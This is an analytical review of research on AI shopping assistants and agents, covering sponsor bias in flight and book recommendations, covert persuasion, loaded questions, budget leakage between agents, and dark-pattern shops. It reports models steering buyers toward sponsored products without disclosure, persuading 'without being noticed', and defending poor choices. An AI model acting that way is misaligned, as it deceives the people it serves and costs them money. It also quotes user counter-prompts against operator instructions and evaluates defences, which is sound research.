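In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They ran 100 trials per model for each experiment. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, while an unsponsored flight on a comparable schedule cost $500 to $700. On average, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0%, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. Every open-weight model recommended the sponsored flight more often to wealthier travellers.

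Their first attempt produced very different numbers. Because the replies are free text, both teams had another language model, called the judge, read and label them. Maier and colleagues worked from the published description alone and made three mistakes that it did not rule out:

- They limited the judge to 64 tokens (words or parts of words). Judges that reason before answering used up the limit and returned nothing, and the program recorded "unclear". The rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7%.
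- Some models delivered their answers in a field meant for reasoning. The program stored an empty reply, so the judge had nothing to read.
- The judge saw the models' private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. It concluded that the models had told the traveller about the sponsorship, and the concealment rate fell to 3%.

Readers would have concluded from the first figure that assistants resist sponsors, and from the third that assistants are open about them. The choice of judge still matters after the corrections. GPT-4o counted 47% of the replies as sponsored recommendations, while the smaller GPT-4o mini counted 71% of the same replies. If every traveller took the advice, the average overpayment would be about $350 by the first count and $530 by the second, using the midpoint of each price range.

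One claimed match with the original study is probably weaker than it looks. Maier and colleagues report a starting tendency α of 0.81 for GPT-3.5, against 0.86 in Wu and colleagues' table. In the formula above, 0.81 means a 69% chance. But the values in the original table appear to be probabilities. They all lie between 0 and 1, and Claude Opus 4.5 has a 0, which would mean a 50% chance in the formula, yet with extended reasoning that model never recommended the sponsored flight to wealthy travellers. The proper comparison is therefore 69% against 86%. Both teams still found that most models often favoured the sponsor.

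### Thirty tokens from the traveller

Maier and colleagues also tried four short additions to the traveller's message, none longer than 30 tokens.

| What the traveller adds | Sponsored flight, open-weight models | Sponsored flight, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser, not the site's | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
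| Pick the cheapest flight at an acceptable time, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Put all the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

After the last request, nine of the twelve models never recommended the sponsored flight, two did so once in 100 trials, and IBM's small granite-4.0-micro did so 8% of the time, down from 48%. The paper's conclusion that this request removes the effect in every model tested is therefore nearly right.

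The paper's title overstates the table's effect. The most effective request also tells the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule works almost as well without a table. Maier and colleagues did not test a request for a table alone. Stating a criterion that leaves the model no room to favour the sponsor seems to protect the traveller.

Payday loans were the exception. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mentioned a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts rely on keywords, so they include replies that name a lender to warn against it, but a check of 30 replies suggested that such cases were rare. Maier and colleagues argue that neither a clever request nor a comparison site would help with payday loans, because a person in distress cannot shop around. They tried their four requests only on flights, so this claim is untested. They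 conclude that safety training is the only control left, and Claude Opus 4.5's results in the original study suggest that such training can work.

### Do people take the advice?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports two experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers, whereas the flight experiments involved no travellers. The researchers published their predictions and methods in advance. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive. One book in five, chosen at random, was secretly sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The chatbot ran on one of five models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

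Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The last column shows how many of the books they named were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| What participants used | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
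| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Conversation alone made little difference. Instructing the models to persuade nearly tripled sponsored choices compared with search, and the results did not differ significantly between the five models. ChatGPT's advertisements, which sit below the answer, resemble the second row more than the third. Designs in which the assistant or a sponsor's agent talks up the product, such as Copilot's "ad voice" and OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, are closer to the third.

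The chatbots seem to have persuaded people partly by neglecting the alternatives. They wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on its rivals. The best predictors of a sponsored choice were caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them. The chatbots chose these tactics themselves in response to each conversation, so the data cannot prove that the tactics caused the choices. They rarely invented facts, so a regulator who checked only for false claims would probably find little.

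Labels and a warning lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The experiment had about 400 people in each group and was designed to detect differences of around 10 points, so labels may well have a small effect. Even so, more than half of the readers would still choose a sponsored book after the site had told them what it was doing. This is a problem for the EU and US rules that rely on disclosure.

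### The one-dollar test

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, and no difference between groups was statistically significant. The researchers infer that the chatbot had convinced people, since those it had merely pushed into a choice would have taken the money.

The test is too coarse to show that nobody lost, because it records only whether readers keep their book or take $1 instead. Suppose the chatbot talks a reader out of a book worth $6 to them and into one worth $3. They would keep either book, so the test misses the $3 loss. It also misses the loss if the books are worth 80 cents and 20 cents, because the reader would take the dollar in both cases. The test registers a loss only when the reader values the book they would have chosen at more than $1 and the one they got at less. With 400 people per group, it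 could also reliably detect only gaps of about nine percentage points or more.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share of people keeping their book barely changed among those who had used search, but it fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had initially kept their book. Some may have realised they did not want the book, and others may have resented the trick.

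The experiment covered one session and one cheap product, a book that participants paid nothing for. Sponsors were drawn at random, whereas a real advertiser would target likely buyers. People spending $900 on a laptop might resist the assistant's recommendations more, or they might rely on them more because laptops are harder to judge.

### Agents working for different parties

In *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) varied who delegates the shopping to the agent, according to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*. They trace bias towards sponsored products to the role the agent is given. This finding is relevant to whether a provider can make an agent loyal by telling it whom it works for.

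Wu and colleagues told models to serve only the traveller, only the company, or both equally. Most models shifted in the expected direction but did not follow the instructions fully. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often under almost every version of the instruction, perhaps because any mention of priorities drew attention to the sponsorship. Their rates were often above 90% even when they were told to serve only the customer. Claude Opus 4.5, without extended reasoning, recommended it less often whichever side it was told to serve. Maier and colleagues found that an instruction to serve only the customer cut the rate at which GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight from 45% to 26%. A request from the traveller for a table and the cheapest acceptable flight cut it to zero.

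Even an agent that serves only the buyer can weaken the buyer's position. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a buyer's agent discussed headphones with a seller's agent for up to four turns. Another agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. Some buyer's agents received a description of their customer, such as a graduate student or an audiophile, but no budget. Others received a dollar budget and were told to keep it secret. The study included 720 conversations, with target amounts from $50 to $500.

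When the agent worked from a description, the estimate rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar in the target, with an average error of $48. With a secret budget, the estimate rose by only 21 cents. Removing every mention of the customer's job, possessions and lifestyle from the conversations only reduced the $1.00 rise to 93 cents. The student's agent still gave clues by weighing up a $40 difference, and the audiophile's agent did so by asking about technical specifications.

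A seller who learns that a buyer would pay $200 for headphones has a reason to ask $190 instead of the usual $150. Alavi and Nozari did not let the seller raise its price, so they measured what the seller could learn about the buyer, not how much more the buyer would be charged. They also chose the maximum price for each type of customer, such as $200 for a travelling consultant. The experiment therefore shows that one copy of a model can recognise the type of customer another copy is playing, but real consultants may differ from the simulated ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part, which probably made the guessing easier. Still, a buyer who gives an agent a confidential limit seems to reveal less than one who describes their life, though the agent's advice is less personal.

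### Steering through the question

An assistant can also favour a sponsor through the questions it asks before any recommendation. *Selective Elicitation* tests this with a simulated shopper who must choose between two products. The shopper has hidden preferences over three features and truthfully answers one question from the assistant. A separate program, which does not know who the sponsor is, then recommends a product. The author compares a neutral question, a question from an assistant aware that the platform profits from one product, and a question from an assistant told to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's.

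Over 40 cases, shoppers ended up with the sponsored product 40% of the time whether or not the incentive was mentioned, and 70% of the time with the loaded question. Merely mentioning the incentive therefore had no effect, whereas soft instructions did in the flight experiments. GPT-6 Sol, which wrote the question, is newer than any model that Wu and colleagues tested, and writing a question is a different task from making a recommendation. Either could explain the difference. The loaded question left 12 shoppers worse off and none better off. By the paper's scoring formula, the average loss was equivalent to a price rise of about $22. The preferences and the formula are both invented, and all the cases follow one template, so the figure is not evidence of what real shoppers would lose.

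One example from the paper shows why such steering is hard to catch. Headphones B are more comfortable, headphones A are better on another feature, and the two have the same battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, leaving out the feature on which A is better. Two shoppers answer "comfort", and both get B.

| Shopper | Score for A | Score for B | Result of getting B |
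|---|---|---|---|
| Cares most about the omitted feature | 0.76 | 0.53 | Worse off |
| Cares most about comfort | 0.53 | 0.80 | Better off |

The two conversations are identical, so an auditor could not tell from them which shopper had lost. A judge model checked 20 of the loaded cases and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, but it marked all 20 questions as failing to cover the real trade-off. Auditors would do better to examine the questions an assistant asks than the logic of its final recommendation.

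### What harm to the buyer means

A sponsored purchase is sometimes the right one. In 16 of the 40 cases in *Selective Elicitation*, the sponsored product suited the shopper best, and choosing it cost nothing. In the book experiment, about a fifth of readers would have picked a sponsored book by chance. Counting sponsored choices therefore measures influence. The buyer's loss depends on what they would otherwise have bought:

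loss = (value − price) of the product they would have chosen − (value − price) of the product they did choose.

Researchers normally see only the product the buyer did choose.

Experimenters can build a shop in which they know the best choice. In *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a shopping agent at a low effort setting, bought the best product 100% of the time without sponsored placements and 63.3% of the time with them. *The Illusion of Choice* gave people and AI agents an assistant that had doctored sources and instructions to reframe the evidence, in an artificial setting with known right answers. Accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points for people and 28 for agents. Both measures count a slightly worse choice the same as a terrible one, and neither covers matters of taste.

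Ordinary quality tests are no substitute for testing whether an assistant favours a sponsor, because a model can score almost as well as before and still send buyers to the wrong seller. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early study of advertising inside chatbot answers, found that instructing a model to insert advertisements lowered its scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%.

Applied to real purchases, the book experiment would need a finer measure than $1. Researchers could ask each reader for the smallest sum they would accept instead of the book, then draw an amount at random and pay it if it at least matches the reader's figure. Readers do best by stating their true value, for the same reason that bidders do in a second-price auction for a single item. Because readers are randomly assigned to the persuasive chatbot, the difference in average value between the groups would estimate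 the average loss in dollars.

A reader who has just heard a book praised may overvalue it. Asking readers to value it again a month later, once they have read or abandoned it, would separate lasting satisfaction from the effect of the sales talk. For flights and shoes, researchers would also have to subtract what each person paid. None of the experiments described here measured harm this way.

### Can buyers protect themselves?

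Maier and colleagues hope to teach people to ask for a neutral comparison, which costs far less than retraining every chatbot. This is good advice for flights, and a buyer could save the request as a standing instruction. But people have to suspect a problem before they look for a defence, and only 22% of readers who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Those who did identified the sponsored book about 80% of the time, so the difficulty is in becoming suspicious at all. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) cites *Ads that Talk Back* as finding that a substantial fraction of readers miss a sponsored recommendation even when the assistant discloses it.

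Careful shoppers don't protect careless ones from an assistant that favours a sponsor. A shop that charges everyone the same price may lower it to keep customers who compare prices, which benefits the rest. An assistant talks to each person separately, so it can answer honestly when one traveller asks for a comparison table and still recommend the sponsored $1,350 flight to everyone else.

The defence also depends on a criterion that the buyer can state. "The cheapest acceptable flight" gives the assistant little scope to favour a sponsor, but buyers have no equivalent criterion for a novel or a mattress. A table also compares only the products the assistant has put in it. In the flight experiment the AI model was given both flights, whereas a real assistant first decides which sellers to search. Even a shortlist containing the best product can mislead. In the model in *Artificial Shoppers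 and Attention Competition*, the other product on the list changes how buyers weigh price against quality and can lead them to a worse purchase.

Maier and colleagues tested buyers' requests to disregard instructions to favour sponsors, but those instructions were mild, and a provider that depended on the income could write firmer ones. Some researchers propose training models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, mainly to stop people from tricking the models, and this would make a buyer's request easier to override. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which follows operators' instructions closely, still recommended the sponsored flight 13% of the time when the traveller asked it to disregard the instruction to favour sponsors.

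Maier and colleagues expect price-comparison sites to limit the damage, as Skyscanner and Kayak did for air fares. But such sites need visitors, and the comparison services that Google pushed down to page four of its search results lost most of theirs. Comparison sites can also take money from sellers, as the student-loan site LendEDU did. A buyer who lets an agent complete purchases without review would never see the table or visit the comparison site, so any protection would have to be in the agent's instructions before it starts shopping.

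## Simulated shops: what AI agents buy

The assistants in the flight and book experiments had instructions to favour a sponsor. An agent without such instructions can still buy badly, because the shop decides which products come first, which ones carry a badge and when an extra charge appears. To measure the effect of these choices, researchers have built simulated shops where they can move or relabel a product and see what the agent buys.

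### Picking the obvious winner

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying*, built a mock shop called ACES. The agent receives a request and a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, and chooses one. The products come from Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste, mousepads and washing machines. The researchers randomize the positions in every run.

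The researchers first checked whether agents could find a product that was plainly the best. All eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. The table shows how often each model bought one of the other seven. An agent choosing at random would do so 87.5% of the time.

| Model | One product 1% cheaper | One product 10% cheaper | One product rated 0.1 higher |
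|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first column matters less than the second, because missing a 1% discount on a $20 mousepad costs the buyer only 20 cents. The newer models were nearly perfect on the second measure. But Claude Sonnet 4 missed the better-rated product four times as often as the version before it. Companies were already using some of the weaker models. GPT-4o powered OpenAI's Operator, and Gemini 2.0 Flash powered Google's Project Mariner.

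The agents' explanations of their mistakes fell into three groups. Some agents treated all the products as identical. Others identified the best product but bought a different one without giving a reason. A third group defended the choice, for example by saying they had picked the "standard" price.

### What a position, a label and a badge are worth

On most real shopping pages, no product is obviously best. In the main experiment, the researchers varied prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly attached one of three kinds of tag: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement by the shop) or a scarcity message. Because of this randomization, differences in product quality cannot explain a tag's effect.

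They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying choices from a fixed set, to nearly 4,000 pages for each AI model. Every product gets a score:

score = position effect + tag effects + a × ln(price) + b × ln(number of reviews) + c × rating + the product's own appeal.

The chance of buying a product is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for every product on the page. Adding x to one product's score therefore multiplies its odds by e to the power x. For example, a product the agent buys 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, "Overall Pick" adds an estimated 1.897 to the score, which multiplies the odds by 6.67 to 0.741, or a 42.6% chance.

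| Change to a product bought 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Scarcity messages had little effect on the first two models and put Gemini off slightly. All three preferred cheaper products with more reviews.

A seller with the "Overall Pick" tag could raise its price by 92% with Claude Sonnet 4, 65% with GPT-4.1 and 138% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and still sell as often. The agents treat the tag as evidence of quality, which is reasonable if the shop awards it honestly. But the shop earns commissions and may sell its own goods, so it could steer agents by choosing who gets the tag, without showing any advertisements.

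Moving a product from the second row to the first also raised its chance of being bought, by about as much as halving its price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only as much as a 15% price cut with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best position differed between models. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 bought 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner sold five times as often in the second or third place of the top row, but the top left corner gave only about half that gain. Sellers who bid for the top position in a keyword auction assume that everyone reads the list in much the same order, which is not true of these agents.

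Advertising can still help a seller despite the sponsored tag, because the experiment measured the tag's effect with position held fixed, and an advertisement can also move a product up the page. The tag is estimated to reduce a product's chance of being chosen as much as a price rise of about 9% with Claude Sonnet 4, 17% with GPT-4.1 and 13% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Moving from the second row to the first would easily make up for that with the first two models, but with Gemini the two effects nearly cancel out.

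A shop that serves agents through a protocol sends them data instead of a page. To test whether position still matters in that case, the researchers gave the agents a plain text list without pictures. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Telling them to ignore position and put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick", but some position bias remained. Travellers in the flight experiments also got better results from a clear criterion than from a general request for fairness.

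### Does position bias survive in newer models?

ACES left out models that reason at length before answering, because shoppers would find them slow. In a later poster, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues extended the work to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. As before, position effects differed between models, the sponsored tag lowered sales and the shop's endorsement raised them. The poster does not report effect sizes.

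Other experiments give conflicting results on whether agents are easier to sway than people. MIT Media Lab researchers built ABxLab, software that edits the pages of an existing website before an agent receives them. In more than 80,000 shopping experiments on 17 models, the order of products, their prices and ratings, and small nudges strongly affected what agents chose. People were far less sensitive to these factors.

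In a study separate from their work on whom agents serve, Wadi and Ma (2026) compared five models with records of real shoppers across 7,000 sessions. The agents inspected more products than people did, and a low rank reduced an agent's chance of inspecting a product less than it reduced a person's. The agents were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list, reflecting language models' known tendency to neglect the middle of long inputs. Rank influenced the final choice mainly when the models ran at low reasoning effort. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared how models and people choose from randomly ordered lists and also found little position bias in most models and more in people.

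Reasoning effort probably explains part of the conflict. An agent that thinks for longer is more even-handed in comparing the products it has found, so ACES, which tested quick models, may overstate the bias of the best current models. But the provider usually decides how long the agent thinks, and a flat subscription gives the provider a reason to choose low effort, the setting at which Wadi and Ma found the bias.

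### The same shelf, different winners

Allouah and colleagues also ran each model 1,000 times per category with shuffled positions and counted the purchases. The models tended to buy a few favourites and ignore other products entirely. The favourites differed between models, and replacing a model with its successor could change market shares drastically, even though the products were the same. A toothpaste brand that sells mainly through one assistant could lose most of its orders the day the provider updates the model.

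The experiment probably overstates how concentrated real demand would be. The requests were deliberately generic, whereas a real buyer might want a particular flavour or already own the matching toothbrush. The agents also chose from one page, without scrolling, reading reviews or opening product pages, where a difference between two toothpastes might become clear.

The researchers then asked what one seller could gain by rewriting its product description. In each category they picked a product the agent bought at least sometimes and gave a second AI model the page, the product's features and the market shares. That model rewrote the description to appeal to the buying agent, with instructions not to invent features or stuff in keywords. The researchers ran the same 200 trials before and after the change.

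Eight categories and three buying models make 24 combinations. The new description produced a statistically significant gain in six of them, or 25%.

| Buying model | Average change in market share | Significant gains |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 points | iPhone cover +9.0, toilet paper +15.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.6 points | Mousepad +21.8, office lamp +16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.8 points | iPhone cover +23.6, toothpaste +9.0 |

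With 200 trials on each side, a product with a 30% share has to gain roughly nine points before the change can be distinguished from chance, so the other 18 combinations may include smaller gains. A gain of 20 points from one rewrite, with the same product at the same price, is large by the standards of ordinary marketing. But only one seller in each category changed its text. If all eight did, some of the gains would cancel out. Sellers who know the agents' habits still have an obvious reason to rewrite their text.

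### When the first offer wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) has agents on both sides of the market, whereas ACES has a page of products and no sellers who can reply. Assistant agents act for customers who want, for example, a meal or a home repair, and service agents act for the competing businesses. An assistant searches for suitable businesses, messages them, receives proposals with prices and pays for the one it accepts.

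The researchers measure consumer welfare, which is the value to each customer of what they wanted and got, minus the price they paid, summed over all customers. For example, if a customer values a repair at $200 and two businesses would both do it properly, one for $150 and the other for $110, the first offer would add $50 to welfare and the second would add $90. The difference between the total and the best that customers could have achieved is the welfare the assistants failed to gain for customers.

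The strongest models came close to the best possible total, but only with an ideal search tool that returned suitable businesses. Their results fell sharply as the market grew. Every model also had a severe first-proposal bias, a tendency to accept whichever proposal arrived first. The researchers put the advantage of a fast response over a better offer at 10 to 30 times. If that ratio is read as the odds between two equally good offers, the faster business would win 91% to 97% of the time.

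Accepting the first proposal is worse for the buyer than favouring the top row, because the agent may never receive the other proposals, whereas an agent that favours the top row has received all eight products. In the example, the $110 business loses the job because its reply took longer. Businesses in such a market would gain more by spending money on faster replies than by cutting prices, much as advertisers in GoTo's early auctions gained by writing faster bidding software.

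The marketplace could stop the race by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together in random order. It might also help if buyers told their agents to get several proposals before choosing, as a person hiring a roofer often asks for three quotes.

This evidence is less representative of today's shopping than the ACES results. The customers and businesses were synthetic, and the models date from 2025. Most orders that agents place still go through web pages designed for people, where there is no seller's agent to reply. The result would apply more directly if sellers' agents became common, and businesses can already run one inside ChatGPT through OpenAI's Sponsored Agents.

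### Shops with favourites of their own

Real shops don't arrange products neutrally. Two of the Magentic researchers, Will Epperson and Zezhou Huang, also worked on *CAVEAT*, which simulates nine marketplaces for laptops, lodging, meals, trainers and other goods and services. An agent searches, opens listings, fills a basket and places the order as it would on a real site.

Every task has exactly one right answer. The request sets firm limits, such as a laptop under $1,000, and asks for the best on certain features, such as the lowest weight and the longest battery life. Only one product in the shop meets every limit and is best on all the requested features, so nobody has to judge how much battery life is worth an extra 100 grams. The shop's favourites are a random selection of the other products.

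The researchers run each task twice with identical products and prices, once in a neutral shop and once in a shop that uses eight commercial techniques to promote the products it favours. The techniques come from academic studies and regulators' guidance. None involves a false statement, and the agent can find every relevant fact before it pays. GPT-5.6 Sol, at low reasoning effort, always bought the right product in the neutral version of the general store. The table shows how often it did so with one technique switched on.

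| Technique | What the shop does | Right product bought |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored placement | Gives paid products prominent places | 63.3% |
| Preferential ranking | Lists its favourites high and buries others | 75.0% |
| Drip pricing | Reveals a necessary cost only late in the purchase | 83.3% |
| Discount claims, preselected extras, scarcity messages, trust badges, added effort | Makes its favourites look better or other choices harder | 90–98% each |
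| All eight together | | 51.7% |

If the top three techniques worked independently, they alone would cut the rate to about 40% (0.633 × 0.75 × 0.833). The actual rate with all eight is higher, so the techniques seem to work largely on the same tasks.

Across all nine marketplaces, agents from five model families bought the right product 78.6% of the time in the neutral shops and 17.3% in the others. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. Fara1.5-27B, a model built to operate computers, fell from 81.7% to 3.3% in the general store. Newer models and longer reasoning helped a lot there.

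| Model | Reasoning effort | Right product bought with all eight techniques on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | Low | About 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Low | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Low | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Low | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 90.0% |

The last row suggests that better models may solve the problem, but each shop in that test had only about 70 products. The researchers also built a store with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. There, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort bought the right product in 90% of the neutral runs but in none of the 50 runs where the shop promoted its favourites. In all 50, it never looked past the first page.

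### Why a careful agent still buys the wrong laptop

The researchers read 200 randomly chosen shopping records and tested the recurring mistakes one at a time.

First, agents stopped searching too early. When the researchers moved one inferior product from its usual place to a sponsored slot near the top, the agent opened its page in all 60 runs, up from 45, and purchases rose from none to 48. The agent had usually found and rejected the product before the move, so the better place must have changed how it judged the product as well as whether it looked.

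In ACES, a sponsored tag put agents off, but that experiment added the tag without changing the product's position. The sponsored slot came with a better position as well as a label, and the position evidently had the larger effect. Sellers buy the slot and the label together, so the slot result is closer to the effect of an actual advertisement.

Agents also assumed priorities that users hadn't stated. A request for a light laptop with a long battery life doesn't say which feature matters more. In 45 of 50 runs in the store with 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the product that was best on the first-mentioned feature among those it had inspected. When the researchers reversed the order of the two features, it followed the new order in 41 of 50 runs. It sometimes explained that the user wanted to prioritise the feature mentioned first. Until agents improve, buyers may benefit from mentioning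 the most important feature first.

Other runs failed after the agent had found the right product. In 23 of them, the agent rejected that product because it had misread, forgotten or misjudged a fact, most often by confusing the list price with the price the buyer would pay. These errors were inconsistent, and in 13 of the 19 combinations of model, task and shop where they occurred, the model succeeded in another run. A shop can make such errors more common by showing the full price late. With drip pricing alone, GPT-5.6 Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, each time the one whose full price appeared late.

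### Making the agent check before it buys

The researchers built a defence based on these findings. Before the agent browses, it lists the firm limits, the features to compare and any priorities the user stated, and this list stays fixed. Before paying, the agent can use a tool that requires it to show, using what it found in the shop, that it has searched enough and that no missing fact could change the choice. Neither part has access to the answers or to the shop's list of favourites. A second group of agents received the same advice as written instructions, without the fixed list or the tool.

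| Setting | No defence | Written advice | List and checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| General store, GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 11.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| Store with 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.0% | 13.3% | 80.0% |

The advice made agents work nearly as long as the full defence did, so extra time alone does not explain the gain. In the large store, the list alone raised the rate to only 6.7%, and the tool alone raised it to 66.7%. Having the tool available led agents to search further before they used it. The large-store percentages come from 15 runs for each method with a defence, so they are imprecise, but a rise from 0% to 80% is too large to be due to chance.

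The defence takes 2.6 times as long as ordinary browsing and 2.3 times as many steps, which raises the provider's computing costs. Shops can also make a wide search harder. The simulated shops, like many real sites, show a robot check to any visitor that sends 80 requests in five minutes, so an agent that opened all 88 pages in that time would trigger it.

The headline figure of 17.3% depends on conditions that differ from those in real shops. Few sites use all eight techniques at full strength on every search, and the researchers describe the combination as a stress test. The simulated shops also chose which products to favour at random, so a prominent position was no guide to quality. On Amazon, a product near the top often has a lower price or better reviews, so an agent that stops on page one will sometimes be right. Most buyers' wishes also do not point to one best product. Stopping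 early does less harm when several products are nearly as good, but the scoring counts a laptop that is 20 grams too heavy as a complete failure.

The single-technique results are easier to apply because sponsored placements and late fees are common and each did harm on its own. GPT-5.6 is no longer OpenAI's newest generation, and the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that its successors will do better in a small shop. The failure in the large store is the one to retest first, because the strongest model failed there at high effort and real marketplaces list far more than the store's 2,112 products.

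The risk is greater for buyers who want an agent that runs on their own computer. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model small enough for this, never bought the right product in 16 tasks in the general store, and its success rate was only 4.2% with the defence. After training on examples produced by GPT-5.6 Sol, it reached 22.9%. In the lodging marketplace, the trained model with the defence succeeded in two of 12 runs (16.7%).

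## How sellers and platforms adapt to AI buyers

Most sellers in the simulated shops never reacted to the agents. Real sellers will rewrite their listings and change their prices once enough customers send agents. Marketplaces will adjust their rankings, and agent providers will try to fix the weaknesses that others exploit. How much buyers gain from using an agent depends on the outcome after all of them have adapted.

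### Two shops and one agent

Suppose two shops sell equally good running shoes and make $10 on each pair. Agents place 100 orders a month and split them evenly between the shops. For $100 a month, a shop can tailor its listing to the agents and win 20 of its rival's orders, unless the rival does the same. The table shows one shop's monthly profit.

| | Rival abstains | Rival tailors |
|---|---|---|
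| Shop abstains | $500 | $300 |
| Shop tailors | $600 | $400 |

Tailoring earns a shop $100 more whatever its rival does, so both shops tailor. Each shop again gets 50 orders but earns $400 instead of $500. Neither gains by stopping alone, which makes this a manipulation equilibrium. Economists call a game with these payoffs a prisoner's dilemma.

Buyers get equally good shoes either way, but they lose if the shops raise prices to cover the $100, or if the shop with the worse shoes is better at tailoring.

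Now suppose the provider trains the agent to discount tailored text. If tailoring wins 12 orders instead of 20, it brings in $120 of profit for $100, and both shops keep paying for it. If it wins only 8, it brings in $80 and both stop. Discounting therefore deters tailoring only when it pushes the extra profit below the cost. That is much harder for expensive goods, because a shop that makes $200 on a mattress recovers its $100 with one extra order.

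Shops that expect to compete for years might hold back, since a shop that gains $100 this month could lose $100 in every later month if its rival retaliates. But each shop would have to notice the other's tailoring, which is harder in a marketplace with thousands of sellers. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) analyses a repeated game of this kind, in which manipulation sometimes fails, and finds that capping the success rate does little to reduce the incentive to manipulate. Audits and closer review of sellers with a record of suspicious edits instead make manipulation more expensive.

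### What rewriting a page achieves

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means rewriting web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it more often. The best-known claim about GEO is that it can raise visibility by "up to 40%". *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a review of 45 studies, traces the figure to an experiment in which GPT-3.5 answered questions from five web pages that the researchers had already selected. Adding quotations to one page raised its share of the answer, weighted toward early passages, from 19.3% to 27.2%. The experiment did not measure whether anyone would find the page, click on it or buy anything.

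Because the five shares add up to 100%, a page can gain share only if others lose it. When pages added references, the source in fifth place gained 115% and the one in first place lost 30%. In a later benchmark covering several subject areas, only three of 54 combinations of method and area produced a significant gain, and the gains shrank as more pages adopted the methods, much as they do in the two-shop game. Rewriting can also make a page less likely to reach the AI model. In a test that included the search stage, rewritten pages appeared among the top 20 results about 9% less often, and the final answers cited them 6% less.

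An AI agent has to find a little-known seller before it can buy from it. *The Discovery Gap* (2026) examined 112 startups and found no significant correlation between their AI optimization scores and their visibility in ChatGPT or Perplexity. Martinez reports that ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the startups' products by name but mentioned them in only 3.3% of general requests.

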